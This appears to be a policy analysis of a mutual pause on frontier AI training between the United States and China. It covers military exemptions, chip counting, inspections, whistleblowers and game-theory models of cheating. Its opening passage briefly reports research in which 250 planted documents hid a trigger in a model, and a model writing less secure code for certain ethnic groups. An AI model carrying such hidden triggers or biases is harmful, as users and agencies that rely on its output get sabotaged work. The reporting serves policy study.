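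Open models would also offset part of a paused country's loss. If American companies stopped training and Chinese ones kept publishing their models, an American agency could download and run them. They would be a poor substitute in secret work. Lohn mentions research in which as few as 250 planted documents hid a trigger in a model, and a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. Beijing could also stop the releases once they began to help the Pentagon more than they helped China.

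Model capability matters most where a machine can check success at once and nobody has to reorganize before using the result. Finding software flaws fits that description closely. A hacking team can start using a new model on rented computers the day it comes out, and can test immediately whether an exploit works. The argument that adoption matters more fits planning, logistics and routine intelligence analysis much better, because staff in those jobs depend on connected data, trained people and orders that others will follow. Weapons autonomy falls in between, since better models speed up the engineering, but factories and field trials limit how fast the later stages can go.

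This would also affect which parts of an agency fell behind first. Suppose the United States halted with a seven-month lead, China caught up after 14 months, and Chinese military networks then took another eight months to install each new model. Chinese planners would first have better models than American planners after 22 months, assuming the Americans had installed their last and best model by then. Chinese hackers wouldn't have to wait the extra eight months, so they would have better models after 14. With a three-month lead and no copying, it would take 11 months for planners and three for hackers.

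Good organization can make up for a model that is some months behind, but it helps less as the gap widens. GPT-4 was the best model in the world in March 2023. A staff that still relied on it today would have little chance of building the exploits that anyone can now get from a free Chinese model, even with excellent training, clean data and every system connected. An agency that halted unilaterally for a year might lose its lead in cyber and not much else. After three or four years, its planners and analysts would probably be at a disadvantage too.

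## Would a moratorium cover military training, and could anyone check?

An armed force that stopped training alone would eventually face a rival with better models. A defense ministry therefore has reason to accept a moratorium only if it also binds the rival's military programs and somebody can check that those programs have stopped training. The text of MIRI's draft agreement meets the first condition, while the other proposals are vaguer about military programs. Checking is harder, because governments are least willing to give inspectors access to the sites that most worry their rivals.

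### Whose training the proposals would stop

Under MIRI's draft agreement (Scher et al.), each member country promises not to conduct training runs above the limits or let anyone under its jurisdiction do so. The draft has no exemption for armed forces or intelligence agencies. The agreement's technical body could permit particular activities that its director considered safe, but the United States and China could each veto the permission, so the Pentagon could not train a new model above the limit without China's consent.

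An intelligence agency would find the rule for medium-sized runs just as hard to accept. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, the operator would have to give the technical body's staff access to all the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors couldn't take data away, and the operator could supervise and log access. But an American agency that wanted to train a model on intercepted Chinese messages would still have to show them to a body that answers to both the Chinese and American governments.

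Smaller training runs need no permission, and the draft doesn't require anyone to declare a cluster as small as sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips. That cluster could fine-tune a 100-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens in about ten hours, so an agency could keep much of its fine-tuning secret.

Field equipment is a less obvious problem. One of the Pentagon's planned portable units, at its full one-megawatt size, could power about 700 H100s, far above the limit of sixteen for undeclared clusters. Its owner would have to register its location and give 14 days' notice before moving the chips, and the technical body shares everything it receives with Washington and Beijing. An army that moved such a unit with a brigade headquarters would therefore tell its main rival where the brigade was going. The draft allows a country to report an emergency transfer afterwards, but armies also move their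 headquarters in exercises and in crises that never become wars.

Under Plan A, all existing and new chips go to data centers that both governments can audit. *Introducing Plan A* makes no exception for the armed forces and mentions military AI mainly as something a cheating government might train on hidden chips. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman counts "who inspects military-linked infrastructure" among the questions governments would really bargain over. He argues that even a verifiable deal will fail if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable.

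The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the least clear of the three. Its pause and charters target companies, which train nearly all the models the Pentagon uses. It might also stop the Pentagon from training a model itself, depending on whom the final text binds. If the text binds "persons", American courts would start by presuming that the word excludes the federal government, as the Supreme Court did in a 2019 case about the Postal Service. The act could bind China's army only through the agreements that the new department would have to seek.

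### What a military exemption would do

Laws on AI commonly leave out the military. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 doesn't apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private company. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature the same year, leaves out national defense altogether and lets governments exclude their national security work as long as they respect international law.

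Those exclusions made agreement easier and did limited damage to the rest of the rules. The AI Act mostly protects people from harmful products and uses. If a hospital's diagnostic software has to meet the act's standards and an army's doesn't, it still protects the hospital's patients.

If a training moratorium exempted even one military program, that program could produce what the agreement is supposed to prevent. In three months, one of the Pentagon's planned national centers, with some 70,000 H100s, could complete a training run more than 500 times MIRI's upper limit and about 50 times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. Macaulay (2026) reported in *The Download* in March that the Pentagon is also planning secure environments where AI companies would train military models on classified data. Staff would not be much of an obstacle. Scher and colleagues cite the head of an Amazon AI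 laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the compute to develop a frontier model, and companies that could no longer train models for the public could lend a defense ministry that many.

Negotiators would be tempted to exempt military training, because a defense secretary who could keep training models would have little reason to fight the treaty. But frontier training would then move from companies that sell access to their models to closed military sites. Beijing can now learn a good deal about American models by using them. Under an exemption, it would know only that the Pentagon was training something. It would probably claim the same exemption, and the two militaries would then keep competing in secret while the models available to the public stayed frozen.

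A military exemption would also make later cheating easier. Scher and colleagues think large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but governments may build them as they take the technology more seriously. An exemption would give them a lawful reason to do so.

### A narrower exemption for fine-tuning

Governments could instead let agencies adapt the models they have without letting them build new ones. They would list the classified sites where agencies may fine-tune, allow only models that predate the agreement, and cap the computation. MIRI's draft already comes close to this for training below 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² FLOP and the ban at 10²³, the main obstacle is the requirement to show training data. Negotiators could drop that requirement at the listed sites and cap each site's total training computation over a year.

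This exemption would weaken oversight, because an inspector who can't see the data can't tell whether an agency is teaching a model to translate a dialect or to automate AI research. Scher and colleagues want the technical body to look for training that automates AI research. The cap would limit how far such training could go but wouldn't rule it out. Even so, this exemption is much safer than a general one, because it doesn't require anyone to keep a large training center.

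Weapons probably need separate treatment. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects detailed rules on mobile AI devices in fields such as weapons to face "severe political challenges". A training moratorium could avoid most of these challenges by not covering the small models on drones.

### Counting chips

Frontier training takes thousands of specialized chips, which few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of them, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data center. Under MIRI's draft, each country would register its clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days, and destroy chips only under supervision.

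Counting chips shows whether any have gone missing, and it is the method closest to being ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start at once by visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras. A less intrusive method would verify each chip's location by how quickly it responds to servers around the world. That requires chips that resist tampering by a government, which Scher and colleagues expect to take two to five years to develop.

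Counting works less well for chips that companies sold before anyone kept track. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips from sales records and other evidence. Scher and colleagues object to measuring success as a percentage, because the danger depends on how many chips remain hidden. If a country had the equivalent of five million H100s, the missing 1.5 percent would equal 75,000 H100s, slightly more than one of the Pentagon's national centers could power.

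According to *Introducing Plan A*, a government would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with its hidden chips. A defense ministry would start worrying much sooner, because a rival could benefit from a secret model only somewhat better than the frozen ones, and the hidden chips in this example could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 16 days. The decade is also a rough estimate. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and reports that team members had different intuitions about them.

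### Finding and inspecting data centers

Each side would also look for buildings that could house training clusters. Satellites can detect construction, power lines and heat, and intelligence services can look for large purchases of chips or electricity. These methods are already in use and need no new technology, but how well they work depends on the size of the site. The table gives Scher and colleagues' judgments about detection and the time each cluster would take to do a given amount of training. The times follow from their figures for sixteen H100s and assume that larger clusters are equally efficient.

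| H100s in the cluster | Could others find it? | Time to reach MIRI's upper limit (10²⁴ FLOP) | Time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, it is hard to hide | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Difficult | 4 months | 32 years |

A small hidden cluster could break MIRI's rule fairly quickly, but the resulting model would be weaker than many that anyone can already download. Training a frontier model would require either a site that intelligence services could probably find or many small sites working together. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings, partly because better methods of distributed training let separate data centers train a single model.

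Satellites can't show what the computers inside a building are doing, so inspectors have to go in. MIRI's draft requires countries to put all but the smallest clusters in declared facilities that inspectors can enter. It suggests that each facility be reachable within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. The draft also allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites, for which the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

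Under the draft, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the agreement's executive council, which at first consists only of the United States and China. Each could therefore block an inspection of its own military sites. This is a serious weakness, although the other side could learn something from a refusal. The treaty banning chemical weapons gives a country no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but no member has ever requested one.

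### Telling training from inference

A frozen model needs chips to run on, and most of those chips can also be used for training. Inspectors at a declared site therefore have to find out what the chips are being used for. In one method, the operator logs every job, inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs to check that the log is accurate, and the operator shows that the logged jobs leave too few chip-hours for a prohibited training run.

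A classified center with 1,000 H100s could reach MIRI's limit on retraining older models in about 28 hours. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for the center's computing during 99.7 percent of the year. To check jobs by repeating them, they would also need a computer that both sides trust not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could distinguish training from inference by electricity use alone if a government was trying to deceive them.

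Limits on the connections between chips look more promising. Chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chatbot's questions and answers contain very little. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything outside. The groups could still answer text questions efficiently but couldn't efficiently train one large model together. Scher and Thiergart think operators could set this up with minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would need physical access.

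This would suit the narrower exemption well. If the chips were H100s, one group of them could fine-tune the 100-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens in about 80 minutes, but would need 25 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The same group could still reach the limit on retraining older models in nine days, so inspectors would need some other check on long jobs.

Limits on connections don't show what a running model is being used for. If existing models can speed up AI research, an agency could use ordinary inference to look for better training methods. Scher and colleagues considered this a minor problem in August 2025 because models then didn't seem capable enough to contribute much. They warned that monitoring would get harder as models improved. METR's finding that AI had probably sped up Anthropic's research suggests that monitoring has become harder.

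### Watching researchers

The hidden cluster of 1,000 chips in the table would need three years to finish training. If the compute needed for training kept falling by two-thirds each year, the same cluster would need about four months after two years. The research limits in MIRI's draft are meant to prevent this, and they are the hardest part to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that might help, including interviews, resident auditors and software that reviews a laboratory's code.

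Small experiments would mostly escape detection. About half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find clusters that small. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. There are also few researchers to watch, perhaps tens of thousands, and most would obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but he calls the figure speculative.

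His estimate covers researchers of all kinds. A state program would have legal protection and money, and it could appeal to its staff's patriotism, so a ban would deter it less. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter pointed out that the American and Chinese governments could probably run covert projects with more compute and knowledge than outsiders have. If researchers found a very efficient training method and both governments knew it, each could use it without the other noticing.

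Whistleblowers could expose a secret program inside a military base, where other methods are weakest. An engineer working on a prohibited training run knows what it is for and may be frightened by it. Scher suggests protecting informants' anonymity, paying them rewards and offering asylum to their whole families. He cites the US financial regulator's program, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could set up the channels quickly, but they can't count on an informant coming forward in time.

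Military secrecy makes reporting much riskier. Today, an American with a security clearance who told a body with Chinese members about a secret project could expect to go to prison. MIRI's draft would void confidentiality agreements for such reports and forbid prosecution, so the United States and China would both have to rewrite their secrecy laws. Soldiers would also need to believe that their commanders would honor these protections. Scher mentions a precedent from 1973, when CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter.

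### Agencies that would watch and be watched

Under a moratorium, the NSA would run frozen models in data centers that China wanted to check, while also looking for Chinese violations. China's intelligence services would be in the same position. MIRI's draft has each country do its own verification, based on its existing intelligence services, because neither would rely entirely on a joint body.

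Agencies watching for violations could use the frozen models to search years of chip sales records or to pick out satellite images that show new power lines. But *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will also produce a flood of disinformation and noise, which makes human sources more important. If that is right, the agencies would face more false leads, and a well-placed engineer could be more useful as a source than many intercepts.

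Under the draft, the technical body is supposed to protect the intelligence that member countries give it, but it also has to pass all of it, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing. If the NSA submitted an intercepted phone call about a hidden Chinese data center, Beijing would learn which line the NSA had tapped. The agency would probably withhold the call and ask for an inspection on weaker evidence. Scher and colleagues say intelligence services must be able to trust the body with their secrets, which is hard to reconcile with this rule. Negotiators could fix this by letting each country decide who sees the intelligence it submits.

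Agencies would also have an interest in what they found. One that badly wanted newer models might interpret doubtful evidence as cheating, because a proven violation could free its own government to resume training. Another might play down a violation to protect a source. A separate verification office with no stake in using the models could reduce the first risk, but political leaders would still be relying on assessments that few outsiders could examine.

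### What an inspector would learn

Inspection can make a country less secure even when it is complying. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An agreement needs enough openness for each side to see that the other is complying, but the same openness can show a rival where a country is weak or what to attack. If reassuring the rival takes more openness than the inspected country can safely allow, no inspection arrangement will satisfy both, even if both would prefer to stop arming.

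One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government had reason to fear that weapons inspections would help its enemies attack it. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that the United States had used the UN inspections as cover for spying on Iraq.

At a classified data center, even simple checks could reveal secrets. A chip count shows roughly how much intelligence material an agency can process. A power meter reading of full load at three in the morning might warn a rival of an operation. The training data would show which communications the agency had intercepted, and the job log might show which questions it was asking.

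Declaring a site also makes it a target. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable if their owner breaks the agreement, but a general who relies on those chips to plan a war would see that as a weakness. The draft allows devices that could switch chips off remotely if the executive council agreed. The United States could block such a decision about its own chips, but it would have to trust that nobody else could operate the switch.

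Coe and Vaynman's argument also suggests that delay makes agreement harder. As training becomes more efficient, inspectors have to check smaller sites to be sure nobody is cheating. Meanwhile, agencies put more of their secrets and daily work on the same computers, so each inspection could expose more.

### Checks that report only compliance

One way around the problem is to give inspectors less but more relevant information. Scher describes AI software that would read an organization's code and report only whether it found prohibited research. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor attached to each AI chip, which could compare the chip's memory with the job the operator had declared. If it worked as intended, inspectors could verify the declaration without seeing the data. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it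 to existing chips.

Both sides would have to trust the equipment. China would suspect that an American processor gave false reports, and the NSA would suspect that a Chinese one copied its data. They could build the equipment together and let each side take apart random samples, but neither could be certain that the other's experts had caught everything. Inspectors would also need to know that the AI software had reviewed all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

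Checking the connection limits would expose less, since inspectors can check cables without seeing what the chips compute. They could inspect and seal the wiring before an agency loaded any secret data, then return to check the seals. They would still learn where the site was and how many chips it had, but a rival with good satellites may already know roughly that much about a large data center. Intelligence agencies would therefore probably find this check the most acceptable.

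MIRI's draft also allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites, with more automated equipment and less access for foreigners. This makes the agreement easier for a defense ministry to accept but weakens checks at the sites a rival suspects most. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries might consider the exception unfair. It would be easier to defend if it applied only to sites whose wiring ruled out large training runs.

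Most of this equipment doesn't exist yet. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the necessary monitoring technology is one to two years away, while Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they studied needed years of research. Harack argues that work done now could reduce the cost of verification and the security concerns. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the US use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures.

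If governments agreed to pause before the equipment was ready, they would have to rely on inspectors visiting data centers in person. Under MIRI's draft agreement, an intelligence agency that refused to let foreign inspectors into its main data center might have to power down the chips there. It could not then run its frozen models at that site, even though the agreement allows it to run them.

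## When would a mutual pause hold?

Inspectors would catch only some of the secret training under a moratorium. Whether imperfect checks are good enough depends on what a government would gain by cheating and how quickly its rival could respond. Economists and political scientists study such problems with games, simplified models in which each side chooses an action and receives a payoff, which represents how much it values the outcome. Nobody has measured these payoffs for the United States or China, but writing down assumed values still helps show which beliefs an agreement depends on.

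### Wanting a pause and cheating on it

Gan, who calculated how long a halted leader would stay ahead, also worked out when two countries would keep an agreement to halt. In his example, each country values survival at 1 and adds 4 for sole control of advanced AI. If both pause or both train, each expects half the control. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if only one trains and 40 percent if both train. Training lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

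| Payoff to one country | Its rival pauses | Its rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It trains | 3.2 | 1.0 |

If both countries pause, each has a 90 percent chance of keeping something worth 3 (survival plus half the control), minus a cost of 0.2, for an expected payoff of 2.5. A country that trains in secret while the other waits has an 80 percent chance of keeping something worth 5, minus a cost of 0.8, for an expected payoff of 3.2. The country that waits gets only 0.6. In an open race, each gets 1.0.

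Training is therefore better for each country whatever the rival does. A country that trains gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival trains. So both countries train and get 1.0 each, although they would each have got 2.5 if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A defense ministry in this position could sincerely support a moratorium, because it prefers 2.5 to 1.0, and still run a secret program.

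### Governments that see the race differently

How a government ranks the outcomes depends on what it believes. Gan assumes that a pause preserves each country's share of control. Suppose one government thinks the race is safe and expects to win 90 percent of control by racing but keep only half under a pause. On Gan's scale, a race is worth 3.8 to that government and a pause 2.8, so it would refuse any agreement to pause, however good the inspections. If both sides prefer the race, game theorists call the situation deadlock.

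Fear changes the order in the other direction. If a government put the risk from its own secret program above 34 percent instead of 20, cheating would be worth less than 2.5. It would then keep the agreement for as long as it trusted its rival to do the same. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, locate the boundary between these two situations in a similar game, where each country chooses between normal and accelerated development. Let *A* be the value of being first, *B* the value of being second, and *x* the chance that a cautious country still beats one that hurries. A country that hurries while its rival is cautious gains

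(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*).

If this gain is larger than *c*, the damage both countries expect from a hurried program, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is smaller, mutual caution is stable, and so is a mutual race. For example, if being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2 and *x* is a quarter, a country gains 2 by hurrying. Mutual caution can then last if the expected damage is 3 but not if it is 1.

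*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if losing control of AI would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of losing control exceeds 10 percent. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that people who want to race should already see this danger, because if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race for it raises the risks of great-power war and of losing control. According to *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse or misalignment, could also create conditions for cooperation.

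*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how the prospect of a mutual pause depends on how much the countries fear a catastrophe. It assumes that a winner who raced has a 15 percent chance of causing one. For evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, the model finds that a mutual pause is stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above about 8.9 times, each country would pause even if the other raced. Between those values, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on whether the countries trust each other. When one country is far ahead, it may pause out of fear while the follower keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

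Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried, and cite polls, expert statements and the AI safety institutes that several countries set up from 2023 on. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper also offers little evidence about defense ministries, whose officials may rank the risk of falling behind much higher than the public does.

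Even a frightened government would race if it expected its rival to race. Verification is therefore useful whether or not a government is tempted to cheat, as Abraham and colleagues conclude. A government that doesn't want to cheat needs to see that its rival has stopped, while one that is tempted has to expect that it would be caught soon enough that it wouldn't benefit.

### How much monitoring is enough?

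Gan's agreement game models governments that are tempted to break a pause. Each country pays for monitoring, then chooses whether to pause or train in secret. If one trains, the other may discover it, but this helps only if the discovery comes within the response window, the time a country has to detect a breakout and restart its own training before the breakout succeeds.

Suppose monitoring would uncover a secret program at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The chance of at least one finding in a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A cheater caught in time ends up in the open race, worth 1.0, and one who escapes gets 3.2. Cheating stops paying better than the agreed 2.5 once the chance of being caught reaches 32 percent. In general, deterrence requires

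*m* ≥ ξ/*w*, where ξ = ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)].

Here *C* is the payoff from mutual restraint, *T* from successful cheating and *R* from the race. The logarithm of 2.2/1.5 is 0.383, so a 12-month window requires a rate of about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

Each country will also pay only so much. Restraint is worth 1.5 more to it than the race, and in Gan's example one finding a month would cost each country 27. The most either would accept is therefore

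*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/η = 1.5/27,

or about 0.056 findings a month, where η is the cost. With a 12-month window, the monitoring that deters cheating costs less than this limit, and an agreement can work. The two amounts are equal when the window is 6.89 months. With any shorter window, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

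In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped training. If both stop, two years later neither will have a better model and the gap between their models will be unchanged. But both will have kept buying chips to run their existing models, and those chips could also train new ones.

Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months. Because research speed rises with the square root of compute, it doubles every year. A secret program that starts in the second year therefore makes the same progress much faster than one that starts on the first day. The follower's progress from copying doesn't speed up this way, because it depends on the gap between the models.

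| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter it | Payoff from the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race has a value of 1.0, so the agreement stops being worthwhile between months 18 and 24. Gan puts the date at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but both governments would refuse to pay for it.

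These figures assume that a government can restart training as soon as it discovers cheating. If restarting takes a month, cooperation is possible only until month 14.8, and if it takes two months, only until month 10.9. Each month of delay in restarting shortens the time the agreement can last by about four months. For comparison, the pause in Plan A is supposed to last five years, and the halt in MIRI's draft could last decades.

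### Closer rivals and cheaper checks

Gan also varied the conditions one at a time.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower gets 41 percent of its initial progress from copying, not 81 | 2.5 |
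| Follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | It can't start |
| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Leader expects 55 percent of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |

An arms agreement is harder to start between evenly matched countries because they have less time to answer a breakout. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. That window is too short for an agreement at the full cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the shortest workable window would fall to 3.45 months, and the same two countries could start an agreement.

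Current estimates put Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones. If copying supplies 80 percent of China's progress, the catch-up formula gives 14 months for a seven-month lead but six for a three-month lead. Under Gan's figures, an agreement could start with a seven-month lead but not with a three-month one. American officials who want a pause to protect a shrinking lead may therefore find it harder to enforce the longer they wait.

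A mutual pause is also harder to sustain when the two sides have unequal prospects. If the leader would win 55 percent of the control in a race, a pause that preserves those shares gives the follower less. The follower is then more tempted to cheat and willing to pay less for monitoring.

Matched safety research helps a mutual pause hold by making it more valuable. In Gan's example, the follower agrees to do as much safety research as the leader while both comply. This cuts the risk under a mutual pause from 10 percent to 6.8 percent, raises the payoff to 2.6 and reduces the shortest workable window to 5.44 months. The benefit disappears if checking the research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

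### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost, and he presents month 18.9 as the result of those choices, not as a forecast. Different beliefs about danger can change that figure drastically. If governments saw no risk of catastrophe, mutual restraint would still beat a race, 2.8 to 2.2, but only because it saved money. Successful cheating would be worth 4.2, and the same formulas would require a response window of 54 months, which is longer than any plausible lead would provide.

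A very high risk of catastrophe can also undermine a pause. In Gan's simulation, as opposed to his payoff table, a race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. A government that believed this might prefer to keep waiting even after it caught its rival cheating, because restarting would make a catastrophe much more likely, so its threat to restart would not deter the rival. In the simulation, safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, and the agreement can work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

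A defense ministry would probably object first to how little the monitoring achieves. At the level that just deters cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68 percent of the time. In Gan's model, the country holds back because it considers the average result, and a one-in-three chance of ending up in a race cancels out the gain. Military planners usually want to know what happens if a rival cheats anyway. Cutting the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent with a 12-month window would require six times as much monitoring, which would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth. Even if the countries spent the agreement's whole value on monitoring, a breakout would succeed about half the time.

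Gan's game also treats the resources used as the only drawback of monitoring. Intelligence agencies may care more about the secrets that inspectors could learn. Including that risk would lower the amount of monitoring each side accepts, and so make the date earlier.

### Does a temporary lead matter?

In the game, a breakout succeeds once the secret program overtakes the frozen leader. In Gan's simulation, the follower can overtake the leader and still lose the race. If the follower starts cheating on the first day and the leader notices nothing for the whole 36-month pause, the follower passes the leader after 12 months. The leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and is still the first to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's speed.

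If reaching that endpoint first is what counts, the follower gains little by cheating, and the shrinking window is much less of a threat. If a temporary lead is useful, a follower that cheats has better models than its rival for at least two years. In that time, a hacking unit could break into power grids or command networks and keep its access for a later war.

Using the secret model might also expose it. A run of unusually skilled intrusions would make the victim suspect that somebody had resumed training, so a careful cheater would have to leave some of its new capability unused. The value of a temporary lead therefore depends on whether the cheater plans to use it in peacetime or save it for a crisis. Gan doesn't value the two uses separately.

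Beijing would instead worry that an American breakout, because it would start from ahead, might create a lead that China could never close. Gan's main example simply assumes that China would have 12 months to respond. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

### What each side knows about the other

Both governments would also have to guess how far apart they were. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modeled states that trade safety for speed in a race for a dangerous military technology. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. They also found that better information about a rival can reduce or increase the danger, because states that discover they are far apart compete less, while those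 that discover they are close have reason to take more risks.

Inspections would supply this kind of information. If inspectors counted China's chips and found far less compute than Washington feared, American officials would be more confident that they could respond to a breakout. They might leave the agreement early if the count revealed far more. Negotiators could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance what each side would do if the first count differed greatly from what it expected.

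Unreleased models add to the uncertainty. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes two companies that see each other's progress only when a model is released. Each company can race or keep pace with safety research, and the danger grows as models get further ahead of that research. If the danger is low, both companies race, however quickly they learn of each other's progress. If it is moderate, restraint can last only when the delay before release is short enough, because a longer delay lets a cheater gain a bigger lead before the other company reacts. If it is high enough, restraint can last with any delay. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, though governments pursue more than profit.

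Faster information can make a pause harder to start. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models two companies that must each decide when to stop for good. If each learns very slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster. If they learn somewhat faster, each may prefer to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. The two governments would have less to gain by waiting if they agreed on a common stopping date and inspectors were already in the data centers.

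### Staying ready to restart

Because each month of delay is so damaging in Gan's game, a country would want to keep its training program ready to restart. It would need engineers who still knew how to run a very large job, chips it could reassign from inference, prepared data and a government able to decide within days. MIRI's draft would make this harder by banning much of the research that keeps engineers' skills current.

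Readiness also makes cheating easier. A team that can restart training within a week of an alarm can do so just as quickly without one, and a rival's intelligence service would see the same preparations in either case. Each country could declare its reserve team and let inspectors watch it, but a classified military team would be the hardest to open to inspection.

The threat also has to be believable. It is under Gan's payoffs, because a country that catches its rival cheating gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by continuing to wait. If the country thought a race had more than about a 53 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, waiting would be the better choice.

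A country can also reduce what a rival would gain from a breakout. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States become more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities, whatever the pace of AI progress. The paper doesn't propose these measures as part of a pause, but they would help a pause hold. If better-protected networks cut the value of a successful breakout from 3.2 to 2.8 on Gan's scale, the shortest workable window would fall from 6.89 months to about 3.3. Armed forces could do much of this work, such as installing security fixes faster, with the models they already have.

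### Limiting the growth of chips

In Gan's model, the response window shrinks only because compute keeps growing. If neither country could add compute, the follower would still need 12 months to catch up after two years of pause. If compute doubled every three months, twice the rate the model assumes, cooperation would end at month 10.9.

A cap on all chips, meant to prevent training, would also disrupt the daily work of armed forces, because it would stop them from adding inference, one of the main ways to get better results from a frozen model. Restricting the connections between chips could be less disruptive, because agencies could then add inference capacity that would be of little use for a large training run.

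Plan A would let the number of chips grow and destroy the additions if the deal collapsed. This would restore the original response window only if the cheater's new chips were among those destroyed. Chips in a hidden data center would survive while the honest country lost its new ones. A limit on chips also would not prevent better training methods, which shorten the window just as extra compute does.

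### A lawful way out

Most arms treaties let a country leave after giving notice. A government that leaves openly gains no head start, because its rival can resume training on the same day. In Gan's game, both would then get the race payoff of 1.0, so neither has a reason to leave while the agreement is worth more than that. Once monitoring becomes too expensive, a government can use a withdrawal clause to end the pause openly instead of cheating.

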